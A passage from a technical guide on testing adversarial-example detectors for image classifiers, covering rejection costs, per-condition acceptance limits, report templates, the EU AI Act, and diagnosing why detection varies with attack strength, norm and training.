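Changing the norm made less difference than changing the attacker's knowledge. The detector flagged 96.1% of L2 PGD attacks at a 1.0% false-alarm rate, and 91.6% of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attacks at a 4.8% false-alarm rate. But when Roth and colleagues designed an attack with the detector in mind, the detection rate for a larger classifier (a Wide ResNet) fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, even with more false alarms. The share of attacks that succeeded undetected rose from about 1% to about 28%.

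### When flagging an alteration is itself a cost

All these calculations treat a flagged attack as a good result. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that flagging can have a serious drawback when the alteration is too small to matter. Their example is a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so a person has to step in even though the classifier could have read the sign correctly.

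One criticism of robust error with detection, a common measure, is that it doesn't count rejecting an altered image as an error, however tiny the alteration. It counts an error if the system mislabels or rejects the clean image, or if any alteration within the budget produces a wrong label that the detector lets through. It is in effect the undetected success rate of an attacker who can try every allowed alteration, plus errors on clean images.

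A defence called CCAT rejects images when the classifier's confidence is low. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.4, it had a robust error with detection of 24.5% and rejected only 1.8% of clean images. But Chen and colleagues could make it reject 99.3% of the test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five steps on the 256-level scale.

They propose charging for each rejection, with a price that falls as the alteration grows. One version of the price is

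(1 − r/ε)ᵗ,

where r is the size of the alteration, ε is the budget and t sets how quickly the price falls. With a budget of 8/255 and t = 2, rejecting an alteration of 2/255 costs 0.56, rejecting one of 4/255 costs 0.25, and rejecting one of 8/255 costs nothing. An undetected wrong answer always costs 1. Each image is scored by the most expensive outcome an attacker can cause, and the average over images is the total robust loss.

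A simpler version sets the penalty at its full value of 1 for alterations up to a certain size and at 0 for larger ones. The table shows the total robust loss on MNIST under this version. CPR, Chen and colleagues' own method, rejects an image if a small further alteration would change its predicted class.

| Full price for rejecting alterations up to | CCAT | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images only) | 0.245 | 0.096 |
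| 0.02 | 0.994 | 0.097 |
| 0.04 | 1.000 | 0.098 |

When rejection carried no penalty, CCAT was the only one of five older methods to score below 1.000, the worst possible loss. Penalizing the rejection of very small alterations removed almost all of that advantage. CPR did not have the lowest loss in every setting. With a budget of 0.3 and the gradually falling penalty at t = 2, its loss was at least 0.130, compared with 0.075 for the best older method.

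Whether a deployer should penalize a detector for rejecting adversarial inputs depends on who the rejection harms. An attacker who marks a road sign can inconvenience every driver who passes it, while one who uploads a slightly altered picture to a website loses only their own upload and may be exposed by the flag.

In the three-strength example, 900 of every 1,000 weak attacks fail to fool the classifier. If the detector flags 40% of these and 40% of the 100 that succeed, it raises 360 flags that prevent no wrong answer and 40 that do. The 360 would be needless interventions in a car but could be useful warnings for a website.

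Honest users also submit images with small changes, such as noise and compression. Chen and colleagues measure the worst alteration an attacker can find, which doesn't show how often these ordinary changes would trigger a flag. A deployer can measure that by adding typical noise and compression to clean images and counting how many are flagged.

### How a good average misleads a deployer

The deployer of detector A sees a mean of 91.2% and may make several mistakes because of it.

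One mistake is to judge the detector by its logs, which record the attacks it catches but not the ones it misses. Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures a month, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the detector's false-alarm rate is 5%. When attacks are spread evenly across the conditions, A flags 912 attacks and 4,950 honest pictures. After attackers discover condition 5, it flags 600 attacks and still flags 4,950 honest pictures. The monthly total falls by about 5%, from 5,862 flags to 5,550. An operator might conclude that attacks were declining, even though the number getting through had risen from 88 to 400.

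Even if staff pick out the real attacks among the flags, the log undercounts attacks from the weak condition. If attacks are spread evenly across conditions, condition 5 accounts for 20% of attacks but only 13% of those logged (120 of 912). Dividing each condition's logged count by its detection rate corrects this (120/0.6 = 200), but only if staff can tell which condition each flagged attack came from and the tested detection rate still holds. It is more reliable to check a random sample of the pictures that passed, or to send known attacks from every condition through the live system and count how many it flags.

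Choosing between products by mean rank creates a different problem, because ranks ignore the size of the differences. Detector A ranks first in four conditions and second in condition 5, for a mean rank of 1.2, while B's mean rank is 1.8. A's mean rank would still be 1.2 if it caught nothing in condition 5.

The most harmful mistake may be relaxing other safeguards. Suppose human reviewers were stopping 70% of attacks before the service bought detector A. The deployer sees the detector's average of 91.2% and ends the reviews.

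| | Attacks spread evenly | All attacks in condition 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 30% pass | 30% pass |
| Detector A only | 8.8% pass | 40% pass |
| Both | 2.6% pass | 12% pass |

Once attackers find condition 5, the service is worse off than it was without a detector. The last row assumes that reviewers and the detector miss attacks independently. If both tend to miss the faintest alterations, more attacks will get through than that row shows. Before removing a safeguard, the deployer should compare the safeguard's miss rate with the detector's worst miss rate, not its average.

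### An acceptance rule

A deployer can avoid these mistakes by deciding before the test what the detector must achieve in every condition. Phone makers already follow a rule of this kind for face and fingerprint unlocking. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts unlocking systems into classes by how often they accept fakes. For the middle of these classes, Android sets an overall acceptance rate of 7% to 20% and a maximum of 40% for any single type of fake, though it strongly recommends no more than 20%. It also allows the phone to reject its owner at most 10% of the time.

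Detector A misses 8.8% of attacks overall and 40% in its worst condition. It would be well within the overall limit, but would only just meet the compulsory limit for each type and would fail the recommended one. Detector B would meet all three limits.

Setting such limits is a matter of judgement. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that some people criticised the top class for allowing up to 7% of fakes to succeed, and wanted a figure closer to 1%.

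For an adversarial-example detector, a workable rule has three limits. The figures here are only examples.

1. In every condition in scope, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is at least 80%.
2. In every condition in scope, the upper end of the interval for the undetected success rate is at most 15%.
3. The upper end of the interval for the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

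The deployer can work out the limits from how many errors the service can handle. If the deployer expects 200 serious attempts a month and can tolerate 30 undetected successes, the limit on undetected success is 15%. If staff can check 5,000 wrongly flagged pictures out of 100,000, the limit on false alarms is 5%.

If an attack always fools the classifier, the 15% limit on undetected success requires a detection rate of at least 85%, so it is stricter than the 80% minimum detection rate. If an attack fools the classifier on fewer than 75% of inputs, the 80% minimum is stricter. The minimum protects the deployer against attackers who discard their failed attempts in advance.

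When an attack fools the classifier on few images, there may be too little data to apply the minimum fairly. With 20 successful attacks, one miss puts the lower end of the Wilson interval at 76%. The tester can attack more images or, if attackers have no copy of the classifier, apply only the limit on undetected success.

Using the ends of the intervals means that a detector passes only if the test data show that it performs well enough. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which set certification rules for biometric systems, use an 80% interval. This extends about 1.28 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval, so the requirement is easier to meet with a small test.

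Because a detector has to pass in every condition, testing more conditions makes a good detector more likely to fail, without making a bad one more likely to pass by luck. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of attacks in each of 20 conditions, and the required minimum is 85%. If results were independent across conditions, it would pass all 20 only about 5% of the time with 400 successful attacks per condition, but about 95% of the time with 1,000. Sharing images between conditions reduces this effect, but a small test can still reject a good detector.

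Testers should also aim for a false-alarm rate of about 3% when setting the threshold. With 1,000 clean test images, the upper end of the interval stays below 5% only if the detector flags 36 or fewer, so a detector set to produce exactly 5% false alarms will usually fail the rule.

### A report template

The core of the report is a table with one row per condition. This table applies the example limits to the three-strength detector, with 1,000 attempted images per row.

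| Condition | Fooled the classifier | Flagged | Detection rate (lower end) | Undetected success (upper end) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 40 | 40% (31%) | 6% (7.6%) | Fails on detection |
| Medium | 700 | 490 | 70% (67%) | 21% (23.6%) | Fails on both |
| Strong | 1,000 | 980 | 98% (97%) | 2% (3.1%) | Passes |

A real table would give the attack method, norm and budget in place of "weak", "medium" and "strong". Around it, the report needs a few more entries:

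- **System tested:** the versions of the classifier and detector, the threshold, any random seed, and any resizing or compression applied to inputs.
- **Scope:** the attacks, norms and budgets covered, what the attacker knows, and the main kinds of attack left out.
- **Clean inputs:** where they came from, how many there were, the false-alarm rate with its interval, and the share flagged after ordinary noise or compression.
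- **Limits:** the acceptance limits, the date when the deployer set them, and the reasons for them.
- **Retesting:** the events that make the result out of date, and who is responsible for acting on them.

The scope entry prevents a common misreading by stating the conditions under which the detector passes. Readers can check "Passes for L-infinity attacks from 1/255 to 8/255 by attackers who do not know about the detector" against their own situation, but "Robust to adversarial examples" is too vague for that. If attackers can learn how the detector works, the scope has to include attacks designed to evade it.

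The deployer should run a full retest after any change to the classifier, the threshold or the way the service prepares images, because each can change the scores or what the detector does with them. When a new attack is published, the deployer needs to test only the new condition. The deployer should also retest after confirming that an attack got through, or when the false-alarm rate on live traffic rises above its limit. Retesting on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, covers changes that nobody noticed.

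The detailed table would also help attackers, so a deployer may prefer to show it only to customers and auditors. Keeping it secret gives limited protection, though, if an attacker can find the weak condition in about 11 attempts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, but the article sets no minimum detection rate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define "consistently", and that one possible reading is low variance over time. They place deliberate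 attacks under the article's cybersecurity paragraph, so it is unclear whether a detector that works much better under one norm than another would break the consistency rule. Article 13 may matter more in practice. It requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness found in testing and any known circumstances that could affect it, which would seem to include conditions in which a detector is known to perform poorly. Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. It leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged, but treats some systems that meet the conditions of Regulation 2024/2847 as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements. According to the European Parliament's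 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published so far for high-risk systems concerns quality management, so providers have no harmonised standard for testing robustness.

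## Finding out why performance varies

A deployer who finds a condition where the detector performs poorly needs to know why, because the cause helps predict which untested attacks will also evade it. The best place to start is the curve of detection against attack strength, whose shape depends largely on what the detector measures.

Strengthening an attack can make it easier for one detector to catch and harder for another, because it usually both enlarges the alteration and makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. The larger alteration helps a detector that measures disturbance in the image, but the added confidence hinders one that relies on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between two predictions.

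Some curves have a more mundane explanation. The attack software may be faulty, the detection threshold may have changed between attack budgets, or the stronger attacks may have succeeded on a different set of images. It makes sense to rule these out first.

### Detection that falls as attacks get stronger

In 2017, Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing, which checks for disagreement between predictions, and it caught nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's attacks with the attacks' confidence set to 10. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, kept the same classifier and thresholds but raised the confidence. The table shows the share of attacks that got past the detector on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attacks aimed for any wrong class, the next class in the list, or the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability.

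| Confidence | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class | Average L2 size (any wrong class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.83 |

With 100 images, the standard error is at most 5 points, so chance cannot explain the rise.

A two-class example shows why a strong attack removes the disagreement. Suppose simplifying the image reduces the wrong class's logit lead by 5. If the lead was 2, it becomes −3, and the probability of the wrong class drops from 88% to 5%. The absolute changes in the two probabilities add up to 1.67, close to the maximum of 2. If the lead was 10, it becomes 5, and the probability drops only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The changes then add up to 0.013, so the detector has almost nothing to measure.

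Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a general version of this. For a prediction to flip, the leading class must fall by some amount a and a rival must rise by some amount b, with a + b at least as large as the original lead. Since a + b is never more than √2 × √(a² + b²), a flip requires

lead ≤ √2 × (Euclidean length of the change in the logits).

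A simplified copy of the image must shift the logits by a length of at least 7.1 to overturn a lead of 10, and by at least 35.4 to overturn a lead of 50. A mild change to the image can therefore undo a weak attack but fail to undo a strong one.

Kalita and Singh also measured the effect. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a small rotation or some blur, and scored how much the label and confidence changed. They compared this score with a simpler detector that flags low-confidence predictions. These are the AUROCs against PGD.

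| L-infinity budget | Consistency score | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.83 | 0.370 |
| 4/255 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| 8/255 | 0.73 | 0.023 |

At the largest budget, attacked images nearly always received more confident predictions than clean ones, so the detector, which flags low confidence, ranked clean images as more suspicious. Reversing the score would give 0.977 at 8/255 but only 0.63 at 2/255. The reversed detector would also miss attacks that stop near the decision boundary, as Gini attacks do.

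Feature squeezing does not always get worse as attacks get stronger. In the MEAD test, its AUROC rose with the L1 budget, over a range that overlaps with Sharma and Chen's. Later studies also disagree about how well it works at similar budgets. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reports that it caught just 4.2% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity budgets of 0.03 and 0.06, with a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.977, also on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The gap could be due to the different classifiers, or to Long and colleagues' use of a statistical model trained on the feature-squeezing measurements instead of a fixed threshold.

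A tester can check the mechanism directly by counting how many of the attacks that the detector missed kept the same wrong label after squeezing. If most did, the attack was too strong for the squeezers. The tester can also check whether such strong attacks are in scope. Sharma and Chen describe their images as having minimal visual distortion, but at a confidence of 50 the largest change to any value averaged 0.13, or about 33/255, which is about four times the common budget of 8/255.

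### Detection that rises as attacks get stronger

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) also measures disagreement, but its detector improves as attacks get stronger. The detector runs two models on the same road scene, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by 50%.

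If the first model finds 8 objects, the second finds 10, and 6 of them match, the matched shares are 75% and 60%. The consistency score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. The detector flags images with low scores. Against PGD attacks on one of the two models, AUROC rose as the L-infinity budget increased from 1/255 to 16/255. At 16/255, it was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of models and 0.999 for the best pair.

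The results probably differ from those of feature squeezing because an object-detection model can be wrong in more ways than a classifier. A CIFAR-10 classifier has nine wrong labels for each image, and a strong attack can easily push the original and the squeezed copy to the same one. A road scene can contain dozens of false objects in any position. Even when an attack on one model also fooled the other, their outputs differed in the number, sizes and types of objects. Pairs of models with similar designs worked best, because attacks transferred between them but had different effects.

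The low AUROC at weak attack strengths is less worrying because weak attacks may do little damage. At 1/255, the attack reduced one box-drawing model's accuracy only from 30.2 to 28.4 on a standard 100-point scale, but at 16/255 accuracy fell to 0.18. The test also counted altered images whether or not the attack had worked, so part of the rise in AUROC may come from more attacks succeeding.

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) makes disagreement possible within a single model. The network predicts a string of bits for each pixel or object instead of a score for each class. Each class has its own string, and any two of these strings differ in half their bits. Only a small part of the possible outputs corresponds to a valid mixture of classes, so an attack that changes the bits tends to produce an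 invalid output. The detector measures how far the output is from the nearest valid mixture. For three different attack objectives, detection rose with the attack budget and then levelled off.

Other detectors measure the alteration itself. *ReLATE+* (2025) examines the frequencies of time series to detect attacks on them. Its detection accuracy was much lower at a budget of 0.01 than at 0.1, and one of its two methods approached 100% against several attacks at 0.2. We would expect this pattern if larger alterations leave larger traces.

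A more effective attack can be harder to detect at the same budget. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. PGD changed this measure less than FGSM did, yet fooled the classifier more often. A detector that performs well against FGSM across budgets can therefore still be weak against PGD at every budget.

### Dips and detectors with several parts

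MagNet combines its detector with a second defence called the reformer. If the detector passes an image, the classifier receives the autoencoder's rebuilt copy instead of the original. Rebuilding often removes a small alteration and restores the correct label. Here is an invented example of how the two defences combine.

| Attack strength | Detector flags | Reformer repairs, of the rest | Gets past both |
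|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 95% | 4.9% |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Strong | 95% | 10% | 4.5% |

The detector gets steadily better and the reformer gets steadily worse, but the system as a whole is weakest in the middle.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found this dip on MNIST at confidence settings between 10 and 20. They give the same explanation, that the reformer was already failing and the detector was not yet effective. They also plotted results for the detector alone and the reformer alone, which is the best way to diagnose a dip.

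The dip appears only when the detector works well against strong attacks. When Aldahdooh and colleagues retested MagNet's detector on MNIST, it caught 41% of ordinary Carlini and Wagner attacks and 100% of high-confidence ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught 13% of the ordinary attacks and 0.5% of the high-confidence ones, so detection did not recover against the stronger attacks. Its false-alarm rate was below 1% in both tests, and a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

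Aldahdooh and colleagues also built a detector, SFAD, which combines several checks. One flags an image when an extra classifier has low confidence in its prediction, and another flags it when that classifier and the original assign different labels. A third uses a learned score for whether to accept the image. The table shows detection rates on MNIST for successful attacks, at a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

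| L-infinity budget | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, all checks | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| FGSM, low confidence only | 61% | 61% | 63% | 89% | 99% |
| FGSM, different labels only | 77% | 74% | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| PGD, all checks | 99% | 97% | 96% | 68% | 59% |
| PGD, low confidence only | 59% | 64% | 71% | 54% | 47% |
| PGD, different labels only | 74% | 70% | 64% | 27% | 19% |

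The FGSM curve is flat because the label check generally became weaker as the budget grew, while the confidence check became strong enough to replace it. Against PGD, both checks were weak at large budgets, so total detection fell sharply.

The attack method is a more likely cause of that fall than the change in the scored images, though that change could explain some of it. PGD fooled the original classifier on about two-fifths of the images at a budget of 0.1 and on all of them at 0.2, so the larger budget added many images that were harder to attack. But FGSM also succeeded on far more images at 0.2 than at 0.1, and the detection rate for FGSM stayed at 97%.

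### Weakness against one norm

Lu and colleagues' main finding about MagNet was that its performance varied with the attack's norm. On MNIST, at most about 10% of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attacks got past it, compared with about 90% of EAD attacks. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 52% and 80%. EAD (elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks) is a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that penalises the L1 size of the alteration as well as its L2 size. It cancels small changes that contribute little and concentrates on the pixels that matter most.

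We can estimate how concentrated an alteration is from its average L1 and L2 sizes. If an attack changes n values by the same amount, its L1 size divided by its L2 size is √n. In Sharma and Chen's CIFAR-10 test at a confidence of 10, the L2 attack had an L1 size of 10.51 and an L2 size of 0.274. The ratio is 38.4, which is what an attack would produce by changing about 1,470 of the 3,072 values equally. EAD had sizes of 6.37 and 0.379, which matches the ratio from changing about 280 values equally.

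Feature squeezing has a similar weakness. At a confidence of 20 on MNIST, 80% of EAD attacks got past it, compared with 15% of L2 attacks. The problem is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of MagNet's autoencoder.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the default autoencoder is better suited to L2 attacks because it learns by minimising squared error. They retrained it to minimise absolute error, the L1 equivalent, but it still resisted L2 attacks and failed against EAD. Adding two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs before and after the autoencoder rebuilds the input cut EAD's best success rate on MNIST from 90% to 56%. This suggests that concentrated changes affect the classifier's output more visibly than they affect the rebuilding error.

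Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce MagNet's published performance and used a version they had trained themselves, so the comparison between norms is more trustworthy than the absolute rates. The published alteration sizes for EAD on MNIST must also contain an error, because the average L1 sizes are smaller than the average L2 sizes, and an alteration's L1 size can never be smaller than its L2 size. This makes it hard to tell how well the two attacks were matched.

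### Is the training attack to blame?

A detector that learns from examples of attacks may miss an attack because its training data included nothing similar. Training the detector on the condition where it fails tests this explanation. If its performance recovers, the training data was the problem. If it doesn't, the detector's measurements may not contain enough information to separate those attacks from clean images.

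Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, ran this test on the LID detector. They started from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used Carlini and Wagner's attack at five confidence settings. They first trained a separate detector for each setting, using the same attack and confidence as in the test, and then trained one detector on all five settings together.

| Confidence | AUROC, matched training | Detection, matched training | Detection, trained on all five |
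|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 42% |

Detection fell by more than half even though each detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on. Unfamiliarity with the attack cannot explain the drop, so the LID measurements themselves must separate high-confidence attacks less well.

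Training on all five settings made the detector perform very evenly, but only by removing its one good result. It would still rank far above the matched detectors if they were compared by standard deviation. Lu and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, so some of the drop could come from a different threshold. But the AUROC at a confidence of 0 also fell, from 0.991 to 0.842, which a different threshold cannot explain.

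Matched training did not remove the norm effect either. At a confidence of 0, LID caught 89% of L2 attacks but 43% of EAD attacks. EAD finds several successful alterations and keeps the smallest, measured here by a combination of L1 and L2. When EAD used L1 alone to choose the smallest, LID caught 65%. This setting changed the detection rate by 22 points, so it belongs in the description of the condition.

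Lu and colleagues also built L2 attacks on a different classifier and tried them on the protected one. As the confidence rose from 0 to 40, LID's detection rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 1% to 18%, but the share of images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector also rose, from 3.7% to 9.6%. The higher detection rate therefore didn't mean better protection. At a confidence of 0, there were few harmful attacks to catch because the protected classifier still labelled 96% of the altered images correctly.

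### Which attacks does training carry over to?

Metzen and colleagues used photographs from ten ImageNet classes to measure how well a detector trained on one attack catches others. The figures below are the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM, L-infinity | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
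| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| BIM, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The detector trained on L2 BIM scored 90% on that attack and 61% on L-infinity BIM. The size of the perturbations is unlikely to explain the gap, because both attacks allowed almost the same maximum L2 length. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the budgets were 800 under L2 and 2 under L-infinity. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the usual input for the classifier, an L-infinity budget of 2 permits an L2 length of up to 776. The pattern of the changes probably mattered more than their size.

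Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best to similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones, but the details depended on the dataset. Detectors trained on DeepFool did well against every attack on ImageNet but transferred poorly to other methods on CIFAR-10, where the norm made much less difference.

For a given attack, detectors trained on a small budget worked well on larger ones, but those trained on a large budget often failed on smaller ones. To see why, suppose clean images score around 0, weak attacks around 2 and strong attacks around 6. A detector trained on weak attacks would learn a cut-off near 1 and catch both kinds, while one trained on strong attacks would learn a cut-off near 3 and miss the weak ones.

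A detector may perform at chance on an attack because its training failed, so a chance-level score alone is not enough reason to give up on that condition. For example, a detector trained on L2 BIM with a budget of 400 did no better than chance on that same attack, but one trained with a budget of 1,200 reached 78% on the budget-400 attack, which shows that the weaker attack was detectable.

Long and colleagues later found larger failures when they trained several detectors on FGSM and tested them on PGD, using CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The Mahalanobis detector in the table measures how far the network's internal activations for an image lie from those typical of each class.

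| Detector | AUROC on PGD, trained on PGD | AUROC on PGD, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| KD-BU | 0.979 | 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.298 |
| LID | 0.948 | 0.827 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.977 | 0.943 |

KD-BU separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly in both cases, but after training on FGSM it ranked them in the wrong order. This is probably because FGSM often leaves an image in a sparse region between classes, while PGD pushes it deep into the region of the wrong class, where its density score is higher than an ordinary image's. A detector that has learned to flag low density would then rate PGD images as unusually safe. When an AUROC is well below 0.5, the tester should plot the raw measurements for clean and attacked images before concluding that the detector has no useful signal.

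### The number of steps

Attack strength can also mean how long the attack searches. Long and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10 for between 10 and 10,000 steps. LID and the Mahalanobis detector became notably worse as the number of steps grew. Feature squeezing and KD-BU were weak against the attack when it ran for only a few steps.

These results make sense because this attack searches for the smallest alteration that works, so extra steps should make the alteration smaller. That would hurt detectors that measure distance from normal images, but it could help feature squeezing, because a small alteration that barely crosses the decision boundary is easier to undo. With PGD, extra steps use the same budget more effectively and tend to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. More steps can therefore have opposite effects on the same detector, depending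 on the attack.

Long and colleagues' own detector stayed fairly stable across this range. It repeatedly blanks out the pixels that most influence the prediction, fills them in with another model, and measures how much the image and the classifier's output change. Their test also counted images with random noise as clean, so a detector could not score well just by flagging any disturbance.

A tester can avoid confusion by recording the attack's success rate and the size of its alterations at each number of steps. If the success rate is still climbing, the attack hasn't finished. If it has levelled off but the alterations are still shrinking, the detection rate may keep changing.

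### From the shape of a curve to its cause

Different causes can produce the same curve shape, so the shape only suggests a cause. The last column of the table gives a test that would support or rule out the most likely cause.

| Shape | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as strength grows | The detector relies on doubt or disagreement, which a strong attack removes | Count how many missed attacks keep the same wrong label on the simplified copy |
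| Rises as strength grows | The detector measures the alteration or the damage it does | Calculate the undetected success rate at small budgets, and repeat with a better-optimised attack |
| Dips in the middle | Two defences cover opposite ends of the range | Plot each defence separately |
| Flat and high | The detector is even, or its false alarms rise with the budget | Check the false-alarm rate at every budget |
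| Flat and close to chance | The measurements carry no information, or training failed | Try a detector trained on a neighbouring budget |
| Low under one norm at every strength | The detector responds poorly to concentrated or to widely spread changes | Match the attacks by success rate, then compare their L1 and L2 sizes |
| High only near the training condition | The detector has learned one attack's pattern | Retrain it on the weak condition and see whether it recovers |
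| AUROC well below 0.5 | The score ranks attacks as safer than clean images | Plot the raw measurements for clean and attacked images |
| Changes with the number of steps | The attack hasn't finished, or is still shrinking its alterations | Record success and size at each number of steps |

Checking flat curves can completely change the conclusion about a detector. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, one of the comparison detectors flagged more than half of the clean images at L2 budgets of 0.4 and above, and all of them at 0.6 and above.

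## Making detection more even

A detector can become more even by getting worse, as LID did after training on five attack strengths at once. A remedy should therefore improve detection in the conditions where the detector did worst, not just the average or the spread.

### Combining detectors against the worst case

Detectors that specialise in different attacks might each catch attacks the others miss. But averaging their outputs can hide a high score from the only detector that recognises an attack. If four detectors output attack probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95, the average is only 0.28.

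*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) derives a rule that protects against the worst case. The rule combines the detectors' outputs into a single probability of an attack, q, where pₖ is the probability according to detector k. It needs no training data, only those outputs for the input in question.

1. Suppose detector k is the right one to trust. The cost of reporting q is the cross-entropy, −pₖ log q − (1 − pₖ) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = pₖ.
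2. The defender doesn't know which detector to trust, so the aim is to choose the q that makes the largest of these costs as small as possible.
3. Each cost is the sum of the entropy of pₖ, which doesn't depend on q, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(pₖ‖q), the extra cost of reporting q instead of pₖ. The largest cost can't exceed the largest entropy plus the largest divergence. Granese and colleagues minimise this upper limit, which means minimising the largest divergence.
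4. Choosing the worst detector is equivalent to choosing the worst set of weights wₖ that add up to 1, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. The problem is now to find the q that minimises the maximum, over all weights, of Σ wₖ D(pₖ‖q).
5. This sum is convex in q and linear in the weights, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the defender to choose the weights first and q afterwards.
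6. For any given weights, the best q is the weighted average Σ wₖ pₖ. The sum then equals the mutual information between the choice of detector and the verdict. A standard procedure, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, finds the weights that maximise it.

Because there are only two verdicts, attack or clean, the exact solution depends only on the lowest and highest of the pₖ. For a fixed q, the divergence is convex in pₖ, so it is largest at one of the two extremes. Call them a and b. The best q makes their divergences equal, which gives

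q = 1 / (1 + exp[(h(b) − h(a)) / (b − a)]),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with natural logarithms. For the four detectors above, q is 0.47 rather than 0.28. If the outputs were 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12, q would be 0.06. One alarmed detector is enough to raise the score sharply, but so is one detector that is wrong about a clean image.

### Did the combination reduce the spread?

Granese and colleagues combined four small networks that take only the classifier's logits as input. They trained each network on PGD attacks with one of the four MEAD objectives, using an L-infinity budget of 0.125 for CIFAR-10. On its own, the network trained on Gini attacks detected 0% of Fisher-Rao attacks at an L1 budget of 40, whereas the combination had an AUROC of 98.8% against them.

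The table compares the combination to NSS, the detector with the best average on CIFAR-10 under MEAD's per-input rule. The standard deviation is across the four norm groups.

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | No norm | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 62.9 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 88.5 | 71.8 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Combination | 76.6 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 5.3 | 53.4 |

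The mean rose and the spread between norms halved. The results by budget are less flattering. These are the AUROCs for L1 attacks.

| L1 budget | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 48.5 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 71.4 | 76.1 |
| Combination | 62.1 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 78.7 | 87.1 | 90.3 | 92.1 |

The combination did better at every budget, but it gained only 3 points at a budget of 10, compared with 19 points at 25 and 30. The gap between the best and worst budgets therefore grew from 28 to 35 points. For PGD under L2, the gap stayed at about 34 or 35 points.

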